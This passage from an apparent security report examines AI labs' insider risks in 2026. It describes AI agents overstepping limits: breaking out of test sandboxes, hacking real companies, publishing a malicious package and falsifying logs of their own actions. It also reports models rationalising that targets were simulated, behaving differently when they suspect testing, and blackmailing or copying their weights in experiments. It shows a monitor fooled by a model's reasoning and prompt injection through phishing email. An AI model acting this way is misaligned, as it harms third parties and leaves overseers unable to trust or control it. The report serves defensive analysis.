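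Many security engineers saw a more ordinary failure. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) criticizes OpenAI for isolating its agents from one another and then giving them all a shared component with network access. Horatau points out that engineers have struggled with sandboxes for more than 30 years. The designers of modern ones, such as those in web browsers, assume that an attacker will eventually break out, so they add further barriers to limit the damage. OpenAI had more reason than most to add such barriers, because it was running models trained to find and exploit flaws.

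The security company Elastic took a similar view of detection, matching each stage of the attack on Hugging Face to behaviour that its detection rules already look for. Elastic sells those rules, and matching an attack to a rule is easier once the victim has published a timeline. Even so, much of what the agents did after getting in relied on familiar techniques.

The record supports the critics' account of the causes. Agents used a shared service and a shared credential, passwords that people had left on the public web, accounts with more permissions than they needed, and a machine without a recent security update. Responders saw the message board on 27 June and let the run continue. Standard security practice addresses every one of these failures. Cutting off the agents' access to the package store would have closed their main route to the internet, and OpenAI eventually removed the store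 from the research environment. OpenAI accepts much of this, writing in the same report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that isolation, strong authentication and minimal permissions are as vital as ever.

OpenAI also overstates the result when it says the incident proved that agents can defeat "hardened production environments". Hugging Face's servers let files from strangers run commands, which is dangerous for a hardened system to allow. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy network, which was hardened. The agents in that test worked alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol played only a small part in the July incident, so the results are not directly comparable. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy is better evidence for OpenAI's claim, even allowing for their head start.

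The critics leave out how quickly the agents found new ways in. Between 26 June and 13 July, they exploited at least four previously unknown flaws in a single product. In 2024, RAND's experts had given an OC3 group a 60–80% chance of finding and exploiting even one. OpenAI fixed one of the flaws by 6 July, and agents had found another way out within about two days. Good isolation would have limited what the agents could do with these flaws, but a defender who relied on fixing each flaw after it was discovered would have kept falling behind.

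iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* separates the two issues well. It was no great surprise that an attacker could link several flaws into one path. It was much more surprising that agents were already so good at finding paths several flaws long. Hugging Face made a similar point when it wrote, in a passage quoted by Fortune, that agents bring "a step increase in the number of paths an attacker can test".

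Both sides are right about different things. The measures that would have protected OpenAI and Hugging Face were already well known, but companies now have less time to apply them fully before an attacker exploits the gaps. Security teams always have more weaknesses than they can fix at once, and they tend to leave until last the ones that an attacker could use only in combination with several others. That was reasonable when a person had to find the combination. Suppose Fenwick's testing system has an account with more permissions than it needs, an old password in a forgotten file and one server that is a month behind on updates. Its team might once have rated each of these "low" and planned to fix them by the end of the year, but several hundred agents that share notes could combine them in a weekend.

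## When the insider is an AI model

In July 2026, agents took over OpenAI's research cluster without having to break into the company first. OpenAI had started them on its own machines and let them use a credential for its package store. The US government's National Insider Threat Task Force defined an insider threat in 2012 as an insider using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. An employee who did the same damage with the same access would fit that definition, even if they meant no harm.

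Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI models already meet both parts of this definition, authorised access and harm. Their examples of access come from the US government, where models run on classified networks and staff can build agents that work with sensitive military data. For harm, they cite experiments in which models leaked information, sabotaged work and lied to the people overseeing them. Models also make plain mistakes, which the definition covers.

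The definition doesn't require intent, so the argument holds whether or not a model can want anything. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff, and that existing programmes don't cover it because most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel". They propose testing models adversarially in place of vetting, extending to them the continuous monitoring that now covers staff on classified networks, and adding further controls to limit the damage if a model gets past both.

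Their memorandum is about government agencies, but at least one lab has reached a similar view. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) adds two risks to the usual ones of stolen weights and research. Anthropic's own models might hack their way out of its systems, and someone might turn its models, or other companies' models, against the company.

### Overstepping, private goals and hijacking

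The most familiar way a model can cause harm is by pursuing its task beyond what anyone has permitted. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described a small case in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had approved neither step. A case at UK AISI is closer to a lab's concerns. A setup error had made a hacking test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

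A model might also have goals of its own. Pistillo and colleagues cite research tests in which models tried to blackmail their developers or copy their own weights elsewhere. At a lab, such copying would amount to weight theft even with no human involved. The evidence for this route is much weaker, since it comes mostly from experiments designed to provoke such behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave the same way in ordinary use.

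Finally, an outsider can hijack a model through text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain described how this could work in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. An attacker sends a phishing email with instructions for an agent that monitors the mailbox, and the agent downloads malicious software. The agencies warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent "as an insider threat", stealing data or disabling defences while the agent appears to work normally.

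Fenwick's coding agent could cause the same loss in all three ways. It might take a password for the storage servers because a test kept failing without one. It might copy the weights for reasons of its own, or send them somewhere because of an instruction in a stranger's bug report. The access logs would show the same credential each time. Rex Booth of SailPoint told SecureWorld that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to distinguish malice from a mistake or a stolen account.

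### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

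All three happened in environments built by Irregular, the security company that also assessed GPT-6 Astra. Claude's task was to find a hidden flag on a fictional company's network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where Claude could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were in fact connected to the internet. The models had their safety training but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its released products.

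| Model | What it did | What it made of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used credentials stolen from a security company | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
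| An internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Took the target for part of the exercise, later concluded that it was real, and stopped |

None of this required a zero-day. Claude mostly used weak passwords, exposed pages and other basic openings.

Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. It found a document telling the fictional company's new developers to install a package that did not exist, and decided to publish one under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. To open an account there, it needed an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for the number, failed, and eventually found a free email service. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that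 the internet was fake, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026.

Hardly anyone noticed these attacks at the time. The earliest dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the tests had internet access until late July. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion. PyPI's automatic security checks did remove the malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. This speed suggests that the evidence had been in Anthropic's records all along. The company later explained that it had generally run automated reviews only after the tests, and on only a sample of transcripts.

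The first review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

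Under CISA's definition, the Claude models were not insider threats to Anthropic, because they harmed third parties and the test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. The incidents are still relevant because they show what models did with access given to them for another purpose. At OpenAI, the agents used similar access against the company itself.

### Did Claude believe the targets were fake?

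In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It reasoned that Claude had been misinformed and arguably had grounds to treat what it found as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had written.

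Anthropic's researchers later reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but generally attacked anyway, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the history of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue.

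The reruns also weakened the most encouraging finding in the July account, that the newest model had stopped when it realised the target was real. When restarted from similar points, that model usually continued the attack, so the original result may have been luck. The reruns made Opus 4.7's behaviour look somewhat better than before. It had assumed that a company was a permitted target because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

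Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This is sensible because a model that discovers a connection can dismiss the second statement as false, but the instruction still applies. Accurate prompts would solve most of the problem if Claude had simply been mistaken, but biased reasoning can get around an instruction too, so a lab also has to block the connection.

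Another test of Mythos 5 better indicates how often it misbehaves when it can reach the internet. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. The rate in Anthropic's first review was only about one in 23,500 (six runs), but that review covered many models and tests, probably including a large number of runs in which the model never had a working connection.

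Other labs had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed one on 5 August. According to The News, Meta attributed it to a configuration error by Irregular that gave the model internet access, and said the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during testing by Irregular. Google said that Gemini guessed a password in one case, used credentials from a public code repository in the other two, and stopped each time after determining that the company was real (quoted in Willison, 2026). Because several competing labs relied on the same small company for testing, its problems with internet access affected all of them.

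### What the Mythos 5.2 results can show

Later Claude models have done better in tests based on these incidents. In one, Anthropic gave models a hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on a different test, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

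These figures are less reassuring because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's measurements, in which an investigator used tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a substantive choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

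A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it expects someone to be checking, or badly because it thinks nothing is real. The second was Mythos 5's stated reason for publishing the malicious package.

Suspicion of being tested could explain the whole drop from 39% to 3.1% only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in about 92% of scenarios. This assumes that it never left the sandbox when it suspected a test, and otherwise left it as often as Mythos 5 did. If it suspected a test in 43% of scenarios, the rate would fall only to about 22%, which suggests a real improvement. But AISI reported in December that, in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider that possibility without acting on it, and these figures come from different tests, so they can't show how much of the drop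 is due to suspicion. The 3.1% is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5 at staying inside a test sandbox, but much weaker evidence about how often an agent with real credentials would exceed its permissions at work.

Anthropic has become less confident as well. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its assessment. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains.

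### Which controls on people also work on models

CISA's revised guide to insider threats is little help here because it doesn't cover AI agents or machine identities, the accounts and keys that software uses to prove its identity. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the guide is part of CISA's physical security work and also covers violence and visitor screening, which may explain its limits. CISA is aware of the problem, since it helped write the May guidance on agents. But if a company's insider-threat team reads only the guide, the company could end up with nobody responsible for its agents.

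Least privilege, the rule that each person gets only the access their job requires, also works well for AI agents. It may even be easier to apply to them, because a company can issue an agent a new credential for every task, which a human employee would find tedious. In the May guidance's example of what happens without it, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments with the agent's permissions. The agencies advise companies to check permissions at each action, since a check made only when the agent starts may be out of date by the time an attacker exploits it.

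But least privilege limits only the access that a lab grants. The agents at OpenAI and the Claude models in Irregular's tests gained more by breaking into systems. A capable agent may be able to get access that an ordinary office worker would usually have to request.

Logging carries over too, and labs can also record a model's written reasoning as it works, which no employer has been able to do with human staff. Anthropic learned from this reasoning that Opus 4.7 knew its target was real. The record is incomplete because models don't write down everything that influences them. There is also too much of it for people to read, and the agencies warn that agents can act faster than human monitors can follow. The agencies recommend keeping agents in areas where they cannot write to the logs. This matters because some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions.

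Separation of duties needs more adaptation because two copies of the same model don't make independent decisions. Companies require two people to approve a large payment because both are unlikely to be dishonest or deceived at once. If each has a 2% chance of approving a fraudulent payment and they decide independently, the chance that both approve it is 0.04%. If the approvers are two copies of the same model, a message that fools one will probably fool the other, so the chance could stay close to 2%.

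Using a second model as a reviewer has a similar weakness. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the summer's incidents, those that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was getting hurt. The May guidance recommends agreement between several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Labs should always treat copying model weights as a high-stakes action.

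Vetting is harder to reproduce. A background check uses a person's past behaviour to predict their future behaviour, and the person stays much the same from one check to the next. RAND advised labs to screen staff with sensitive access every six months. In about that time, between June and November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, each of which needed a new assessment. The nearest equivalent to vetting is testing before release, and Anthropic admits that its tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. But labs can test a model in a way that employers can't test a person, by putting it back in the same situation hundreds of times and changing one detail, as Anthropic did in its reruns.

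Deterrence hardly applies to AI models. An employee who steals risks losing their job and going to prison, but a court can't imprison a model, and a lab that shuts down one copy can start another. In July, some of OpenAI's agents knowingly risked their own success to help the rest of the group, which suggests that threatening to end a run wouldn't have stopped them. Developers can train against bad behaviour, but a model punished whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the monitoring in its training environments so as not to encourage this.

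Many security checks also rely on an employee being in one place at a time, so they flag an account that logs in from London and Singapore within an hour. A model can run as hundreds of copies in several data centres, and each copy may start further agents without its operator noticing. The Claude runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each involved only one copy, but they lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, longer than a normal shift. The May guidance recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a register of all agents, and refusing access to any that aren't on it. Fenwick's staff list has a single entry for "coding agent". If forty copies are running under that entry and one starts reading files on the storage servers, the security team needs to know which one to stop.

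## Two breaches at Anthropic through contractors and third-party software

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet in the incidents the company disclosed in July. Two breaches of Anthropic's own defences that year also came through outside companies. In April, a small group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. In October, a security startup said that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems through business software made by other companies.

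### A Discord group gets a restricted model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It believed the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks, so it gave access only to selected partners, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On the same day, a handful of people in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, gained unauthorised access to the model. The Next Web describes the channel as dedicated to gathering information about unreleased AI models. The members' names are not public.

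The group tried several approaches before one worked, according to VKTR. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group combined the login details of one member, who was a contractor for Anthropic, with information from a data leak at Mercor, another supplier to AI labs. The leaked information was already public, so the group did not have to break into Mercor.

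The criminal group GTG-50020 tried to reach a pre-release Claude model and failed on every route. The Discord group had a member with a working login, which mattered more than hacking skill. Under CISA's definition, that member was an insider and the rest were outsiders. A lab that plans for insiders and outsiders separately could easily overlook a group that contains both.

Bloomberg made the access public on 21 April, two weeks after it began. The group had given Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the login evidently still worked at that point. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning a system in which an outside company worked with its models. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. The reference to a report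 suggests that Anthropic learned of the problem from outside, though it does not rule out an earlier alert.

A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group used the model regularly, but for harmless tasks and not for hacking (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). Anthropic could check this against its records if the vendor's system kept full ones, but outsiders can't. If the claim is true, it may help explain why the access lasted. Misuse monitoring is designed to detect dangerous requests, and ordinary requests from a contractor's account look like normal work.

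Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) questions whether the restricted release was secure. The restriction kept the model away from nearly everyone who might have wanted to misuse it, but its purpose was to control who could use a dangerous capability, and it failed to do that from the first day. Defenders have a head start of roughly half a year between the release of a strong closed model and the arrival of an open-weight equivalent, but they had none against this group.

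### Using a model and stealing its weights

Nobody has reported that the Discord group copied the weights of Mythos Preview. The group's members could send the model requests and read the answers, as a customer would, which gave them much less than stealing the weights would have.

| | Unauthorised use | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On computers that the lab or its partners control | On the thief's own computers |
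| What the lab can see | Every request, if it keeps records and someone checks them | Nothing |
| Safeguards | Whatever the lab has put on that version | The thief can remove them |
| How the lab can end it | By closing the account | It can't |
| What the intruder can do | Give the model tasks and collect its answers | The same, and also retrain the model, copy it or sell it |

Stealing a model is worse than gaining temporary access to it, mainly because theft is permanent. But an intruder who wants to attack a particular company next week doesn't need to steal the model. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended cyber range, in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, seven independent attempts on a similar network would have about a 92% chance of at least one success. Two weeks of access might have been enough for that, if the contractor's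 version had complied with the requests.

An intruder could also use a lab's strongest model to look for a way to access the lab's weights, or save the model's answers and train a rival model on them, a technique called distillation. The distilled model is usually weaker than the original, but the intruder keeps it after the lab closes the account.

RAND's security levels cover only the theft of weights, so a lab could meet one while unauthorised people regularly used its most dangerous model. If a lab restricts a model because of what people might do with it, its threat model needs a separate entry for unauthorised use that covers every contractor and partner who can log in.

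### Cathedral's agents reach Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral is a months-old startup founded by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. It sells AI-driven cybersecurity, with a focus on military uses. On 26 October 2026, the *Washington Post* reported on a draft of Cathedral's account of how its AI agents had got into Anthropic. Most other coverage of the case is based on that article, so it does not independently confirm the *Post*'s reporting.

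Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which lets outside researchers test the company's systems and rewards them for reporting flaws. According to Anthropic, the researchers first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then turned to the business software it uses for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral said that its agents found paths to sensitive information there in less than 12 hours. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that this information included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

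Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had gained access to a "limited set" of these systems, including ones that held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. The intrusion is good evidence that an outsider could have read a large amount of Anthropic's internal business data, but it doesn't establish how much Cathedral read.

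### What Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about

Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes the company as saying it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. Anthropic did better here than in the Mythos case, where strangers had access for two weeks. However, the word "some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest of Cathedral's activity. It is also unclear whether "the same day" runs from Anthropic's first alert or from Cathedral's report.

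Even a same-day response may be too slow to protect meeting notes and chat messages, which an intruder can copy in minutes.

Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its testing. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral replied that it had limited its access to data in line with best practice in security research. Both statements could be true, because a researcher can read very little data and still fail to report everything the agents tried. Anthropic needs a complete list of what they tried to be sure that it has closed every path and replaced every exposed password. Such a list is harder to produce when agents do the testing, because they can take thousands of actions.

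They disagree most sharply about how much the intrusion matters. In its report, Cathedral described the intrusion as a wake-up call for every American company. An unnamed Trump administration official told the *Washington Post* that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the national security implications.

The official is probably right that a capable state could have reached the same systems, but the description of Cathedral understates its resources and expertise. The startup had raised $160 million and had contracts with at least three federal agencies, and one of its founders had been the Pentagon's chief data officer, so its success does not show that amateurs could do the same. Anthropic is right that getting into a personnel system is far from stealing a frontier model. Its list of what stayed safe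 is reassuring about the weights, but gives little indication of whether the exposed data could help someone else reach them later.

Neither company is a neutral source. Cathedral sells AI-driven security and gained much publicity from the case. Yildirim notes that the same founder was reportedly involved in an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and did so on 19 November, less than four weeks after the story appeared. Both companies accept that outsiders got into a limited set of business systems through other companies' software, and this is the most reliable part of the record.

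### How much of the intrusion the AI did

Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* gives the clearest description of the agents' role, which was to automate the search for access paths through applications connected to Anthropic's internal systems. According to the article, "under 12 hours" covers only the successful phase of the search. If the failed attempts on Anthropic's own software took three days, for example, the whole effort took about three and a half days, which is about seven times the headline figure but still fast for an intrusion into a frontier lab.

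Press accounts do not report how agents and people divided the work. For the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could compare the hours Claude worked with the minutes operators spent approving its actions. There are no such figures for Cathedral, nor any indication of which AI model its agents used. A person may have decided to give up on Anthropic's own software and try its suppliers, which was probably the most important decision in the operation. People may also have chosen which applications to search, or checked each flaw before the agents used it.

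The public record therefore supports the claim that agents did much of the searching, but not that they carried out the intrusion on their own. Le Monde Informatique adds that automation still depends on flaws to exploit. The software's makers, whose names are not public, had left such flaws in place. A skilled human team might have found them too, though probably more slowly.

### How business records could help someone steal weights

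Nobody has reported an attack on model weights that began with stolen business records, so any account of how one might work is inference. The inference requires fairly few assumptions, because many intrusions depend on persuading an employee to do something, and business records contain much of the information a stranger would need to do that.

Suppose a thief has copied Fenwick's meeting notes, job offers and internal messages. The notes reveal the code name of the unreleased model, who works on it and who can approve access to the storage servers. The messages show how those people write to one another and when one of them will be travelling. The job offers identify an engineer who starts on Monday and has never heard the manager's voice. The thief could pose as the manager, mention a project outsiders aren't supposed to know about, and ask the new engineer for help with an urgent problem.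 Salary records could also help someone choose which employees to try to bribe.

AI makes such records more useful because a model can read thousands of pages and pick out the few facts that matter. It can also imitate a person's writing style.

The Mythos case is a partial precedent. The Discord group combined information leaked from Mercor with a login from another supplier, and neither seems to have been enough alone. Whoever leaked Mercor's data need not have had Anthropic in mind. Even when a company loses only business data, it can't know what someone will later combine it with.

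If Fenwick followed RAND's advice, a thief who tricked one employee would still have difficulty stealing the weights, because few people could copy them and a cap on outgoing data would limit what any one stolen account could remove. Stolen records are therefore more dangerous at a lab with weak internal barriers, where tricking one employee may be enough.

Some of the records might be worth stealing in their own right, because they can reveal training methods. Yildirim reports that officials in Washington worry that Chinese hackers will obtain Anthropic's trade secrets and use them to match its models. No published account indicates that Cathedral read any training methods.

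Labs' own AI products can hold similar material. Yildirim mentions another so-called ethical hack, this time of OpenAI, in which software flaws exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Such accounts may contain questions about unreleased work, but Yildirim doesn't say what was in these.

### Why automated search makes every supplier more expensive

Large companies connect many outside applications to their systems, including those for payroll and customer records. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, called the risk from these connections an enormous problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). The risk is not new, but each new connection adds more of it when attackers can search for weaknesses automatically.

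Suppose Fenwick connects 150 outside applications, and each has a 1% chance of containing a way in that a competent search would find. A human team with time to examine five of them has about a 5% chance of finding one. Agents that examine all 150 have about a 78% chance. If Fenwick then disconnects half of its applications, the human team's chance stays the same because the team can still examine five, but the agents' chance falls to about 53%.

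The extra applications added almost no risk against the human team, which was unlikely to look at most of them, but each one adds to the risk against agents. The figures are invented, and a good human team would do better than 5% because it would start with the applications most likely to be weak. But the difference would remain as long as people could examine only a fraction of what agents can.

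Yildirim cites a Reuters report on a recent campaign in which a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents powered by DeepSeek and Claude Code against more than 1,200 business websites and broke into more than 100, or roughly one in twelve. Someone working manually might have given up after the first few failures, but an attacker with agents can keep trying sites until some attempts succeed.

Automation also changes what attackers can do after breaking into a supplier. The SolarWinds intruders followed up on only about 1% of the organisations that installed their backdoor, partly because a person had to run each attack. Intruders using AI agents could pursue many more. A frontier lab would probably have been among that 1% anyway, so this matters more for the lab's smaller suppliers. A maintenance firm that attackers would once have ignored may hold a credential for a lab's testing system.

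AI products are also adding connections to company systems. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems, for example to search a company's files or update its customer records. The connecting software becomes another piece of outside code with access to the company's data. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that two years later, researchers at the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the standard. In controlled experiments, they bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services and identified ways such flaws could expose private networks. They did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

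Fixes were available for five flaws that the researchers had made public, but many of the dozens they had reported privately still had no fix. An AI lab that uses the affected software can't repair it as it would its own code. Until the supplier fixes the flaws, the lab can only disconnect the software or restrict what it can access, but it may not know that the flaws exist. Similarly, other companies that use the software Cathedral exploited can't identify it from the public accounts.

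Anthropic's own figures suggest that outside developers fix vulnerabilities much more slowly than a lab fixes its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company made those fixes in its internal systems. In the same programme, Anthropic also found 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and had confirmation that developers had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. The true share may be higher because some patches may not have been confirmed yet, and some of the vulnerabilities may have been reported only recently.

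In January 2027, Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws of this kind, which is the time the finder gives developers before making a flaw public. A short period puts pressure on slow developers and lets users learn sooner that they are exposed, but attackers can read the same announcement. If a project misses the deadline, any lab that depends on it will have to protect itself immediately, because agents can begin searching for unpatched copies the same day.

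## Employees, recruits and outside assessors as insider risks

Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's business records over the internet, but the best-known accusation against a lab employee in 2026 involves a much older method, a hidden recording device. OpenAI's staff found it on 30 September behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial.

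### The recording device at OpenAI

Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there. Prosecutors allege that he hid the device around 28 September, which would mean it went unnoticed for about two days. People using the room discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The single charge, intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI dismissed him on the day of his arrest, and he entered his plea on 6 November.

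Much of the published evidence is camera footage. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says that camera filmed him checking behind the television. But nobody has shown that the device captured a conversation. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI copied the device's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files.

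The intended recipient of any recording is also unclear. Prosecutors pointed to family travel bookings they linked to the Saudi government, and the defence gave a family explanation for one of them. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Judge Alex Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond on 24 November and said there was "no spy story" at that point. According to the defence motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no grounds to assume the investigation was complete. The trial should begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's report on the bail ruling (2026).

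OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That reduces the concern about stolen files, but a microphone records speech, which can reveal a training method. None of the controls that RAND recommends for weights, such as caps on outgoing data, would detect a recorder in a television.

The court papers allege that AI helped with the hidden microphone, though hiding one doesn't require AI. They describe requests for help building the recorder, sent from a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife, whom prosecutors have not charged. About six weeks earlier, he had allegedly asked an internal OpenAI productivity agent which rooms hosted important meetings and where outside partners usually met. Using the agent let him avoid asking a colleague, who might have found the questions odd, but its records preserved his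 exact words for investigators. OpenAI says it also used its own models to work out where the device had come from.

### Documents that left with employees

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took much more material over a much longer period. It described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large AI models, and included chip designs. When the US Department of Justice announced his indictment, it said he had moved files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies.

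Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). That is about eight pages per working day, too little to stand out by volume. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload and less than two weeks before he resigned. No one had stopped him by then. Federal agents arrested him in March 2024.

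In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft convictions. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

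In the ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This helped Ding on the espionage charges, but it is worrying for labs, because if a disorganised thief can keep going for the better part of a year, a careful one might never appear in a court record.

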